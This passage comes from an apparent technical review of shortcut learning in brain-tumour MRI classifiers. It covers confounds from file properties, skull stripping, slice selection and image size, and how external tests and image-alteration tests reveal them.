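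They score 65.2% on the four-class task, against 42.3% for the source. They may distinguish smaller batches of images within each source, but some of the gain could come from the anatomy. A detailed picture takes more bytes to store as a JPEG, so a slice full of brain folds makes a larger file than one with a wide dark background. Overall brightness is tied even more closely to the tumour, because a large tumour that takes up the contrast agent raises it.

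The networks receive only the decoded pixels, resized to a fixed grid, and not the header, so they can detect differences in file settings only from the traces left in those pixels. But pixels can also carry cues that no header records, such as a scanner's pattern of uneven brightness, so a network could have more to exploit than the header classifier does. The header score may therefore not be an upper bound on the non-anatomical information that a source makes available, as Vangala and colleagues describe it.

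Such a cue raises the test score only if it also predicts the label in the test set, which depends on how that set was made. On children's chest X-rays, the same method of predicting the diagnosis from file properties scored 99.2% in cross-validation within the training folder but 49.6%, or chance, on the official test set. A network that learned this cue would lose accuracy on that test set. In the Kaggle composite, file properties predict the label in both folders, so learning the cue raises the test score.

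### Borders, rotated copies and skulls

Export programs may add black margins, crop tightly around the head or print letters in a corner. A background that looks black can have pixel values of exactly zero in one collection and contain faint noise or compression specks in another. Auditors can measure how much of the frame the head fills, along with the average and spread of the pixel values in a strip around the edge. A small classifier trained only on that strip shows whether these differences predict the label.

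Some border cues come from enlarging one class with altered copies. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that the "aug" copies among the Kaggle meningiomas differ from their originals in rotation or brightness. Rotating a square image leaves empty triangles at the corners unless the software fills or crops them. If the triangles remain, a classifier could use them to predict meningioma. This cue could help with at most 203 of the 1,800 meningiomas (11%). Developers can weaken it by rotating training images from every class in the same way.

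Skull stripping is a standard preparation step that deletes everything outside the brain from a scan. It becomes a cue when researchers combine a stripped collection with an unstripped one. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) shows images from two widely used collections side by side, a healthy brain from IXI as a T1 image and a tumour from BraTS as a FLAIR image with the skull removed. A network trained on both collections in these forms could tell the classes apart by the skull alone, or by whether grey or white matter is brighter.

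Removing the skull from every image eliminates that difference, but it also creates a sharp new edge around the brain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that this step steered networks towards volume cues.

### Contrast, plane and image size

The Kaggle composite mixes contrasts and planes. Figshare contains only contrast-enhanced T1 images, so any T2 or FLAIR image in the composite must come from another source. Fateh and colleagues selected only T1 images from the composite for BRISC2025 because T1 shows tumour boundaries well. This also removed a possible cue to the source. Where records omit the contrast type, auditors can estimate it by comparing the brightness of fluid, grey matter and white matter.

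The slice plane can become a cue because doctors view different tumours from different directions. If most pituitary tumours in a dataset were in sagittal slices and most gliomas in axial ones, the plane would predict the tumour type. A table of class by plane is enough to check this. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) reports that the BRISC2025 training set has 1,067 tumour-free images after removing duplicates, with 352 (33%), 310 (29%) and 405 (38%) in the three planes. The plane is uninformative only if each tumour class has similar proportions.

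Networks need images of a fixed size, and resizing turns differences in the original dimensions into differences in sharpness. Of the 7,216 images that Asare examined, 5,014 measure 512 × 512 pixels and 345 measure 225 × 225. Resizing to 224 × 224 barely changes the smaller images but shrinks each side of the larger ones by a factor of 2.3. If the network takes 448 × 448 images instead, resizing blurs the smaller images by stretching them to twice their width. Forcing an oblong image into a square also makes the head look wider or narrower than it is.

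Cropping cannot remove these cues, because each affects both the tumour and its surroundings. Auditors should instead resize the images exactly as they will be resized for the network, then compare the amount of fine detail in each class. If tumour-free images are consistently sharper, for example, auditors should then compare only images of the same original size. If the difference disappears, it came from the resizing.

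### Recognising the site from the brain alone

Differences between scanners are harder to list because many have no name or record. One way around this is to train a network to identify the hospital each scan came from, without specifying which differences to use. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) did this in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, using 1,880 T1-weighted brain scans from 41 sites. The scans came from studies of Parkinson's disease, and 46% were of patients with the disease.

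The team removed the skull from every scan, gave all scans the same resolution, corrected gradual changes in brightness and aligned each brain to a standard atlas. They then trained the same type of network on three versions of the scans, using 80% of each site's scans for training and 20% for testing:

| Input | Sites identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Prepared T1 scans | 85% |
| The same scans after histogram matching | 85% |
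| Maps of local volume change | 54% |

Random guessing among 41 sites would be right about 2.4% of the time, although always naming the largest site would do better because the sites differ in size. As a control, the team randomly divided all the scans into ten artificial sites of 188 each. Networks identified these with about 10% accuracy, which is chance. The high scores for the real sites therefore reflect differences between them.

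Histogram matching adjusts a scan's brightness values so that their overall distribution resembles that of a reference, here the atlas. It applies one function $x' = f(x)$ to the whole scan, so it cannot correct local differences. If a scanner's receiver coil makes the left side of the head 10% brighter, the same tissue might measure 550 on the left and 500 on the right. Because the function depends only on brightness, making the two sides match would also merge tissues whose true values are 550 and 500.

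For the volume maps, the team computed how much each part of the atlas had to expand or shrink to match a person's brain. The maps store the natural logarithm of the ratio of the person's volume to the atlas volume, so a region twice as large as in the atlas gets 0.69 and one half as large gets −0.69. The maps contain no brightness values, yet the network still identified the site of over half the scans. Errors in aligning the brains, distortions from the scanner or real differences between the people scanned could each account for part of this.

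The 85% reflects differences in disease as well as in scanners. The proportion of patients and the stage of their disease varied between sites, and a statistical test found that both disease status and scanner type contributed significantly to the networks' accuracy. An auditor of a tumour dataset can reduce this problem by training the site classifier on a single class, for example only gliomas from two hospitals. The diagnosis then cannot help the network identify the hospital, although tumour grade, age or treatment still might.

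A successful site classifier also does not prove that a disease classifier uses the same information. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* tested a disease classifier more directly, using scans from the same database. It took a network that recognised Parkinson's disease with 74% accuracy, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer to predict other properties. The retrained layer, called a linear probe, makes its predictions from the network's embeddings. It identified the site with 71% accuracy, the scanner type with 79% and the person's sex with 75%. The disease network had therefore kept information about the site, even though it was not trained to identify it. The probe does not show how much that information affected the diagnosis.

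### Brain shape after skull removal

Databases also differ in the shape of the brains they contain. For example, brains shrink with age, so scans of young volunteers and older patients will typically show different brain outlines. In *An unexpected confounder* (2024), Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika showed that networks classifying scans from different databases use brain shape even where it has no clinical relevance. They point out that removing the skull from scans is a standard preparation step, but researchers had not considered the shape of the remaining brain as a possible confounder. They also present a two-step method for deciding whether a given factor is a confounder.

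The usual way to align brains does not remove differences in shape. Affine registration moves, turns, scales and slants the whole brain with a single formula,

$$\mathbf{x}' = M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the position of a point, $M$ is a 3 × 3 matrix and $\mathbf{b}$ is a shift. These twelve numbers can match the overall length, width and height of two brains, but not every bulge and hollow in their outlines. Deformable registration can move neighbouring points by different amounts. Wargnier Dauchelle and colleagues used it to align the outlines of all the brains, and report that this freed the classification from the effect of brain shape.

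For two-dimensional tumour images, auditors can run a simpler version of this comparison: fill each brain outline with a single grey value and train a classifier on the silhouettes. A high score would show that the outline predicts the label, but not whether the database or the disease is the cause. A meningioma, for example, can press on the brain from outside and change its shape. Comparing tumour and tumour-free images from the same database helps separate these causes. The outline also varies with the height of the slice, so the images compared should come from about the same level.

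### Slices chosen by someone who knew the diagnosis

The choice of slice is easy to overlook because it leaves no mark on the image. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat found such a bias in a public collection. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its questioners. In several experiments, Wallis and Buvat classified tumours with high accuracy "even with no information regarding the tumour itself". They proposed that the radiologists' choice of two-dimensional slices had put information about the diagnosis into the rest of the image.

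The Figshare collection shows how this can happen. *Retrieval of Brain Tumors with Region-Specific Bag-of-Visual-Words Representations in Contrast-Enhanced MRI Images* reports that radiologists at the collection's two hospitals consulted the pathology report and then selected the slices that best represented the disease. *Content-Based Image Retrieval Using Spatial Layout Information*, which also used scans from these hospitals, describes taking the slice with the largest visible tumour and 1 to 10 adjacent slices. *Retrieval of Brain Tumors by Adaptive Spatial Pooling and Fisher Vector Representation* likewise reports a preference for large tumours in the public release.

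Under these rules, the slice's position depends on the tumour's position. Axial slices chosen to show pituitary tumours pass through the lower part of the head, often at the level of the eyes. Many gliomas and meningiomas lie higher up. Even with the tumour covered, the surrounding anatomy shows the height of the slice and therefore which tumours are likely.

To see how much this could help, suppose that eye sockets appear in 90% of pituitary slices and 20% of the others. These percentages are invented, but Figshare does have 930 pituitary slices and 2,134 others. The probability of a pituitary tumour when eye sockets are visible would then be

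$$\frac{0.9 \times 930}{0.9 \times 930 + 0.2 \times 2{,}134} = 66\%$$

compared with 30% for a slice picked at random. The eye sockets more than double the probability without any evidence of a tumour.

A tumour's location is legitimate evidence of its type, but a slice's position indicates that location only if someone has already found the tumour and chosen the slice to show it. A full examination includes slices through the eyes whether the patient has a pituitary tumour, a glioma or no tumour. A network that learned to associate eye sockets with pituitary tumours from selected slices could therefore predict a pituitary tumour for every patient when given the full examination.

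Splitting the data by patient does not remove this cue, because the radiologists chose slices for the test patients in the same way. Taking both classes from the same scans does not necessarily remove it. For a second dataset, *AUCp* took 828 tumour-free and 1,948 tumour slices from the FLAIR scans of 200 BraTS patients. Both classes came from the same scans, so the scanner and preparation cannot predict the label. But a tumour-free slice from a patient with a tumour must lie above or below the tumour, so slices near the top and bottom of the brain are probably more often tumour-free.

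Auditors can compare the heights of slices between classes to see whether height is tied to the tumour label. If the slice positions are missing, they can estimate them from landmarks such as the eyes and the fluid-filled ventricles, or cover the tumour and check whether a classifier still recognises its type. They can then match the classes by height, for example by pairing each tumour slice with a tumour-free slice from the same level of another person's head.

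When Wallis and Buvat published their finding, they reported that no other paper using the dataset had mentioned the bias. Later work on public tumour collections has not consistently accounted for it. In their 2026 audit, Vangala and colleagues checked Figshare-derived collections for copied images, shared patients and class-source confounding, but not for how radiologists chose the slices.

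## Testing on a separate dataset and explaining the loss

An audit can show that a cue predicts the tumour label, but not how well a network will do where that cue is missing or points to a different diagnosis. That requires an external test, which few studies include. Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd (2026), in *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, found an external or cross-dataset test in only 15 of 117 studies (13%). The 117 include work on outlining and grading tumours as well as identifying their type. Among the 28 classification studies in the review's comparison, 19 reported accuracies above 98% on Figshare or Kaggle images, while only four had any external validation. One person did all the screening. The count also relies on how studies describe their own data, so some of the 15 may have used test images that overlap with their training images.

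### The steps of an external test

1. Choose images from patients and scanners that contributed nothing to the training data.
2. Compare them with the training images and remove any copies.
3. Match the labels of the two datasets.
4. Freeze the network, the image preparation and every threshold.
5. Run the test once.
6. Report the results for each class and each source, with intervals.

The new dataset should have tumour and tumour-free images from the same scanners, so that class-source confounding does not distort the test as well.

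Labels need matching because datasets divide diagnoses differently. Metastases have no label in a four-class network, so testers should leave them out of the accuracy figure and report separately how the network classified them. Some datasets record only whether there is a tumour. For these, testers have to decide before they see any results whether to use the network's most likely single class or the combined probability of its three tumour classes. If a network gives probabilities of 0.30 for glioma, 0.25 for meningioma, 0.05 for pituitary tumour and 0.40 for no tumour, its most likely class is "no tumour", but the three tumour classes add up to 0.60.

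Freezing applies to everything that developers have fitted to data, including the temperature, a number $T$ by which they divide the network's scores before the softmax to make its confidence more realistic. Fitting even a small adjustment to the test data can raise the score. Asare used validation data to fit a rule for combining six networks and reached 95.8% on the internal test. The same kind of rule reached 97.5% when fitted to other parts of the test set. Picking the best of several networks by their external scores is also fitting, so a fair estimate of the chosen network's performance requires another new dataset.

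For an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% interval is roughly

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 77.6% on 1,675 images gives an interval of ±2.0 points. The formula assumes that every image is independent, but a network that misreads one slice of a tumour will often misread the next. If each patient has $m$ slices and the results for slices of one patient have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of images is

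$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If each patient had 10 slices with a correlation of 0.5, both figures invented for illustration, 1,675 images would carry about as much information as 305 independent ones, and the interval would widen to ±4.7 points. Testers with patient identifiers can account for this correlation by resampling whole patients instead of images.

Small classes need their own confidence intervals. A network that labels all 222 tumour-free images correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1.3% for that class, even if the images are independent.

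Overall accuracy can hide weak results on images from one source. On Asare's internal test, the six networks had an overall accuracy of about 95%, but they scored 98–100% on images from Figshare and only 80–85% on those from SARTAJ.

### Copies in BDNeuro-MRI

For the external test, Asare removed 4,266 of BDNeuro-MRI's 5,941 images (71.8%) because they were near-duplicates of Kaggle images. The removed images included 61% of the gliomas, 79% of the meningiomas, 81% of the pituitary tumours and 72% of the tumour-free images. This left 1,675 images and raised the share of gliomas from 37% to 51%.

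Without this screening, the copies would have hidden most of the loss in accuracy. One of the six networks, MedSigLIP-448, labelled 1,300 of the 1,675 remaining images correctly, or 77.6%. If it had also labelled 99% of the copies correctly, its accuracy on the whole dataset would have been

$$\frac{1{,}300 + 4{,}223}{5{,}941} = 93.0\%$$

That looks like a modest drop from its internal accuracy of 95.4%.

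The networks may still have seen some of the 1,675 images before. Asare did not look for mirrored or rotated copies, which Duong and colleagues found in large numbers within the Kaggle composite. Accuracies were 0.3 to 0.9 points lower on a stricter set of 1,485 images, which excluded every image whose hash was close to that of a Kaggle image. The origin of the remaining images is also uncertain, because a collection from one hospital should not contain thousands of images from other public datasets. Asare therefore calls this a partially independent test.

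### Six networks with similar internal accuracy

The six networks differ in design and in what they learned before their MRI training. EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The other four are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Only MedSigLIP-448 had already been trained on medical images, which were paired with text.

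| Network | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary | No tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 97.7% | 96.1% | 92.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0% | 93.1% | 93.4% | 97.4% | 85.6% | 96.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 99.4% | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 96.4% | 61.1% | 100% |
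| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 98.4% | 67.4% | 100% |

The last four columns give the sensitivity for each class in the external test. No two networks differed significantly on the internal test after correction for multiple comparisons, but 12 of the 15 pairs did on the external test. MedSigLIP-448 had the highest validation accuracy, 99.4%, so a developer who chose a network on that basis would have picked the one that did worst on the external data.

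ViT-L/16's overall accuracy barely changed, but its sensitivity for glioma rose from 84.0% to 94.2%, while its sensitivity for tumour-free images fell from 99.3% to 92.8%. Five of the six networks recognised gliomas better in the external test than in the internal one, possibly because some glioma labels in the Kaggle test folder are wrong. Every network recognised at least 98% of pituitary tumours in the internal test, but these were the hardest class for five of the six in the external test.

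Asare trained each network only once, so the differences in the table may partly reflect the individual training runs rather than the networks' designs. In a separate experiment, changing the number of images per training step and how pixel values were scaled lowered one network's internal accuracy by 1.7 points. Retraining MedSigLIP-448 could also change its external result.

### MedSigLIP-448's 375 errors

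The published sensitivities show how many images of each class MedSigLIP-448 got wrong:

| True class | Images | Sensitivity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 862 | 67.9% | 277 |
| Meningioma | 306 | 98.4% | 5 |
| Pituitary | 285 | 67.4% | 93 |
| No tumour | 222 | 100% | 0 |
| All | 1,675 | 77.6% | 375 |

The specificities show which wrong labels the network gave. Specificity for "no tumour" was 77.7%, and 1,453 images contain a tumour, so the network labelled about 1,453 × 0.223 = 324 tumours as "no tumour". Specificity for meningioma was 96.3%, so it labelled about 51 other tumours as meningiomas. These two kinds of error add up to 375. The network did not mislabel any image as a glioma or a pituitary tumour.

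MedSigLIP-448 thus missed 22% of the tumours in the external dataset. Its internal results imply that it missed about 23 of 1,200 there, or 1.9%. Swin-V2-S had the second-largest loss, and about 192 of its 234 external errors were also tumours that it labelled "no tumour".

A test with only the three tumour classes could have hidden this failure. MedSigLIP-448 classified 1,078 of the 1,453 tumour images correctly (74.2%). If the testers had removed the "no tumour" option and made the network choose a tumour type, its accuracy could have been as high as 96.5%, because only the 51 images it had assigned to the wrong tumour type would have been certain errors.

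The network's AUC, averaged over the four classes, barely changed, from 0.985 on the internal data to 0.981 on the external data. The network therefore still ranked the images almost as well, but its decision thresholds no longer suited the external images.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose something about the new images adds a constant $b$ to the network's score for "no tumour". If $p$ is the old probability of no tumour and $p'$ the new one, then

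$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $b = 3$, the odds of "no tumour" increase twentyfold. A tumour image with a "no tumour" probability of 0.10 moves to 0.69, so the network now misses the tumour. A tumour-free image moves from 0.90 to 0.99. The tumour-free image still has the higher probability, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two again. Asare kept the internal settings, as an external test requires, so the published results do not show how much accuracy a new threshold would recover.

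The network's confidence also became misleading. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\ldots,B_M$ by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For MedSigLIP-448, ECE rose from 0.039 to 0.205. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 98% while its accuracy was 77.6%. The temperature probably contributed, because a value below 1 makes predictions more confident, and Asare had fitted a value of 0.58 on validation images that the network almost always labelled correctly. Scaling by temperature does not change which class has the highest probability, so it did not cause the wrong labels.

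A shortcut could explain the shift towards "no tumour". Most tumour-free training images came from Br35H, so the network may have learned to associate that dataset's sharpness or brightness with the absence of a tumour. If the new images resemble Br35H in these respects, the network would tend to predict "no tumour".

But real differences between the tumours could have the same effect. If the new tumours are smaller or take up less contrast agent, their scans show weaker signs of disease. The results by class fit this explanation at least as well. MedSigLIP-448 recognised 98% of meningiomas, which usually brighten strongly. It missed many pituitary tumours, which are often small, and many gliomas, some of which do not brighten at all.

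Asare suggests that MedSigLIP-448 may encode more information about the source than the other networks, but does not claim to have proved it. A linear probe on its embeddings told Figshare tumours from SARTAJ tumours with 86.4% accuracy, the highest of the six. However, probes on the other five networks reached 82.3% to 84.8%, so the difference is small. Higher probe accuracy also did not consistently go with larger losses. The probe did slightly worse on Swin-V2-S than on ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, although Swin-V2-S lost over four times as much accuracy.

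Image size is another possible cause. MedSigLIP-448 takes images of 448 × 448 pixels, while the other five take 224 × 224 or 256 × 256. Asare also trained a 224-pixel version, which scored 95.3% internally, but the external results do not include it. Testing it on the same 1,675 images would help show whether size matters.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers without a new dataset can hold back one of those they already have. In a leave-one-dataset-out test with datasets $D_1,\ldots,D_M$, they train a network on all the datasets except $D_m$ and measure its accuracy on $D_m$. They repeat this with each dataset held out in turn.

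An external test evaluates the network that the developers intend to use, while a leave-one-dataset-out test evaluates their method for building a network, because each round trains a different one. Leaving out each dataset in turn can give several results instead of one, but if the developers then train a final network on all the datasets, they have not tested that network on outside images. The datasets also must not share images. For example, leaving out Figshare while training on the Kaggle composite would test a network on many of its own training images.

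Gupta and Gupta combined four public datasets and removed duplicates before training six networks. They could run only one round of the test, because only one dataset, published by Lakshan Cooray, had all four classes. They compared the results with cross-validation on all four datasets:

| Network | Cross-validation | Held-out dataset | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.2% | 78.4% | 19.8 |
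| Xception | 97.4% | 76.6% | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.2% | 71.7% | 23.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 98.4% | 66.2% | 32.2 |
| Baseline CNN | 89.5% | 65.3% | 24.2 |
| Attention CNN | 80.7% | 56.5% | 24.2 |

ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 did not differ significantly in cross-validation, but they were 12 points apart on the held-out dataset. The three networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, did best on the held-out data. Their earlier training may have given them features that depend less on a particular MRI collection, although they also differ from the other networks in design.

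Holding out the Cooray dataset removed about 35,500 of the original 49,200 images. At most 13,700 remained for training, compared with about 32,500 in each round of cross-validation. Figshare, one of the three remaining datasets, has no tumour-free images, so those had to come from the other two, which probably linked class and source more closely. The size of the loss may be due as much to these changes in the training data as to the networks.

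### Separating the causes of a loss

Several causes can lower an external score, and more than one may be at work. Each calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Change the suspected cue and leave the tumour as it is | Predictions change with the cue |
| Wrong or differently defined labels | Have specialists relabel a random sample without seeing the predictions | Accuracy rises with the new labels |
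| Other contrasts or planes | Score only images whose contrast and plane also occur in training | Most of the loss disappears |
| Different mix of cases | Give the classes their internal proportions; compare tumours of similar size and grade | Most of the loss disappears |
| Leakage in the internal score | Repeat the internal test without copies or shared patients | The internal score falls towards the external one |
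| Fewer training images, in a leave-one-dataset-out test | Train on an equally small set that includes the held-out source | Accuracy on that source stays low |

Specialists should relabel a random sample that includes correct predictions as well as errors. If they review only the errors, they can find labelling mistakes that counted against the network but will miss those that counted in its favour, so the corrected accuracy can rise but not fall.

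All six networks in Asare's study classified the same 1,675 images. ViT-L/16 made 84 errors and MedSigLIP-448 made 375, so at least 291 of MedSigLIP-448's errors were on images where ViT-L/16 agreed with the label. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain those errors, unless ViT-L/16 had learned to make the same mistakes. Unfamiliar contrasts or planes could still explain them, because one network may handle such images better than another.

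The mix of classes explains about a third of the loss. The internal test had equal numbers of each class, while gliomas made up 51% of the external images. Giving each class equal weight in the external test produces a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{67.9 + 98.4 + 67.4 + 100}{4} = 83.4\%$$

The larger share of gliomas therefore accounts for 5.8 of the 17.8 points, leaving 12.0. Swin-V2-S had a balanced accuracy of 86.1%, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy, so the class mix explains almost none of its loss.

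The effect of leakage on the internal score is harder to separate. MedSigLIP-448 scored 91.2% on the 773 internal images that Asare classed as clean, which is 13.6 points above its external score. ViT-L/16, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, EfficientNetV2-M and DINOv2-L scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher on the external images than on the clean internal ones. But the clean images are also a poor baseline, because they include a batch of gliomas that may be mislabelled.

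In Gupta and Gupta's experiment, the Cooray images do not seem inherently hard to classify. ShuffleNetV2 made 638 errors in cross-validation. At least 26,900 of the images in that test came from the Cooray dataset, even if all the duplicates the researchers removed were from it. If all 638 errors were on Cooray images, accuracy on them would still be 97.6%, but it fell to 66.2% when training included no images from that dataset. A labelling convention specific to the dataset could produce this difference, but random labelling errors could not, because a network cannot learn to predict them.

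Leakage may also have raised the cross-validation score. Gupta and Gupta's groups of similar images contained only 1.014 images on average, so they did little to keep slices from one patient together. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from shared patients and how much from the unfamiliar source.

The researchers did not report results by class for the held-out dataset, so it is unclear whether ShuffleNetV2 missed tumours or confused their types. In cross-validation, its most common mistake was confusing gliomas and meningiomas. Results by class would show whether the unfamiliar images caused more of these mistakes or a new kind of failure, as with MedSigLIP-448.

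### Studies that report small losses

Some studies report almost no loss of accuracy on new data. Pant, Pramanik and Zhao (2026), in *A Robust ConvNeXt-Based Framework for Efficient, Generalizable, and Explainable Brain Tumor Classification*, trained a network on the largest of four public datasets and tested it on the other three. It reached accuracies of 99.83%, 99.69% and 99.86%, about the same as on validation images from the training dataset.

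A peer reviewer asked whether leakage could explain such high accuracy. In their published reply, Pant and colleagues state that the three test datasets share no images and that they kept whole datasets separate. They do not mention comparing the test images with the training dataset, and an overlap there would raise the score. Keeping named datasets apart would not have caught the copies in BDNeuro-MRI. The results could reflect good generalisation, but widespread copying would produce the same near-perfect scores. Pant and colleagues do acknowledge that consistent scanning protocols or image selection in public datasets could introduce bias.

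Çifçi, Karataş and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence using hospital data in *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*. They trained a Swin-Tiny network on 8,040 slices from Bandırma Onyedi Eylül University Hospital in Turkey. The network scored 97.4% internally and 94.8% on all 6,000 images of BRISC2025, which come from the earlier Kaggle composite. The composite's named sources do not include this hospital, so the training and test images are less likely to overlap than images from two public collections. However, Çifçi and colleagues do not describe a search for copies.

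The loss of 2.6 points may even overstate the effect of changing datasets. The hospital slices had no patient identifiers, so slices from one scan could be in both the training and test sets. When the team grouped slices by similarity and scan order to approximate separate scans, internal accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.5 points, to about 95%. The network's accuracy on BRISC2025 was less than one point below that.

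That result is surprisingly good given the difference between the datasets. Çifçi and colleagues trained only on axial slices, whereas BRISC2025 also has coronal and sagittal ones. They describe BRISC2025 as entirely axial in one place and as covering all three planes in another. They also report a significance test that, according to their limitations section, they could not perform.

If a third of the BRISC2025 slices are axial and the network labelled 97.4% of those correctly, it must have labelled about 93.5% of the others correctly, though they show planes that were not in its training data. Accuracy for each plane would show whether it did. The other obvious explanation is that the hospital slices and BRISC2025 share some images, which a search for copies would test.

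## Testing for shortcuts by altering the image

A drop in external accuracy has several possible causes. Testers can check for a suspected shortcut more directly by changing it, leaving the tumour as it is, and running the same network again. If $x_i$ is an image, $\tilde{x}_i$ its altered copy and $\hat{y}$ the network's answer, the prediction change rate over $N$ images is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

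where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. This rate catches changes that accuracy can hide. If an alteration turns 20 correct answers wrong and 14 wrong answers correct, accuracy on 1,600 images falls by only 0.4 points, although at least 34 answers have changed.

Two further tests don't alter the images. One checks whether an image's source can be identified from the network's embeddings, and the other uses images whose class differs from the one usually associated with their source.

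| Test | Result that suggests a shortcut | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the background | Answers change | Whether the network uses a cue inside the head |
| Blank the brain | Accuracy stays well above chance | Whether the network uses the background when the brain is visible |
| Remove the tumour and fill the gap | The network still names the tumour | Whether the remaining evidence is a shortcut or real anatomy |
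| Add a suspected artefact | Answers move towards the class linked to it | Whether the network uses other cues |
| Swap the scanner style | Answers change although the anatomy does not | Whether the style or a flaw in the altered image is responsible |
| Predict the source from embeddings | None on its own; high accuracy shows only that the information is available | Whether the network uses that information |
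| Test images whose source and class disagree | Wrong answers match the source | Whether wrong labels or hard cases produce the same errors |

### Blanking the background or the brain

Asare blanked first the background and then the brain in all 1,600 test images from the Kaggle composite. A program blurred each image slightly, split its pixels into dark and bright, kept the largest connected bright area, filled any holes in it and widened it by three pixels. To choose the brightness threshold $t$, it used Otsu's method, which maximises

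$$w_0(t)\,w_1(t)\,\bigl(\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\bigr)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average brightness. None of these steps separates the brain from the skull and scalp, so the "brain" mask probably covers the whole head in many slices. The "background" is then mainly the air around the head, with any margins and printed text.

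| Network | Accuracy with background blanked | Loss (points) | Accuracy with brain blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 94.4% | 1.1 | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 94.1% | 0.9 | 27.7% |
| Swin-V2-S | 93.2% | 1.3 | 39.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.6% | 0.6 | 27.4% |
| DINOv2-L | 94.4% | 0.4 | 32.4% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 94.1% | 1.3 | 25.9% |

Blanking the background reduced accuracy by a statistically significant amount for every network except DINOv2-L. The highest accuracy in the study with the brain blanked was 40.3%, from a 448-pixel version of ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny.

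The networks can therefore classify nearly all the images without the background, but they may still use it when it is there. Suppose there are only two classes, and a network's score for the correct one is 6 higher than its score for the other, with half of this lead coming from the head and half from the background. Blanking the background lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.998 to 0.95, but the answer stays the same. Comparing probabilities as well as answers would reveal that the network was using the background.

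The small losses may not all come from missing cues. A head cut out against pure black looks unlike any training image, and the unfamiliar edge could cause errors by itself. One way to check is to swap backgrounds between images instead of blanking them. If a tumour image gets a higher "no tumour" probability with a background from a tumour-free image than with one from another tumour image, the background is affecting the classifier's output.

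The results with the brain blanked are even harder to interpret. Each class has 400 test images, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 25%. EfficientNetV2-M's 25.8% could mean that it gave nearly every image the same label because the images were unlike any it had trained on. Swin-V2-S labelled 638 of the 1,600 images correctly, far more than chance would explain, so it must have used some evidence outside the mask.

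Swin-V2-S also had the second-largest loss on BDNeuro-MRI. But MedSigLIP-448, which had the largest, scored close to chance with the brain blanked, so the test gives no evidence that the background caused its failure. This kind of test could not detect a difference in sharpness or contrast across the whole image, because the difference would remain after the background is blanked.

### How much the background contains

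Asare also measured how much information about the class the background contains, using three networks before any training on the tumour dataset. Asare trained separate linear probes to predict the class from the networks' embeddings of complete images, images with the background blanked, and images with the brain blanked.

| Network before tumour training | Complete images | Background blanked | Brain blanked |
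|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 91.5% | 90.8% | 84.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 93.0% | 93.4% | 88.5% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 93.8% | 94.4% | 85.3% |

With the brain blanked, the probe for MedSigLIP-448 scored 85.3%, while the fully trained tumour classifier scored 25.9%. These results are compatible because the probe was trained on blanked images, so it could learn which background features went with each class, while the classifier was trained only on complete images. The probe's score shows that the background contains information about the class, but the classifier may not have learned to use it.

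Leakage could have raised the probes' accuracy. If a test image has a copy in the training folder, blanking out both brains leaves two nearly identical backgrounds. The probes could then get some labels right by memorising training backgrounds, as a classifier can by memorising complete images.

The shape of the blanked area also shows the size and outline of the head, and often the plane and height of the slice. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* gives an idea of how informative an outline can be. The study trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from ordinary T1 scans and from copies reduced to pure black and white. At the lowest brightness threshold, average accuracy on the black-and-white copies was 62.5% with the skull left in and 78.1% with it removed. Skull-stripped scans with all their grey values gave only slightly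 higher accuracy, 81.6%.

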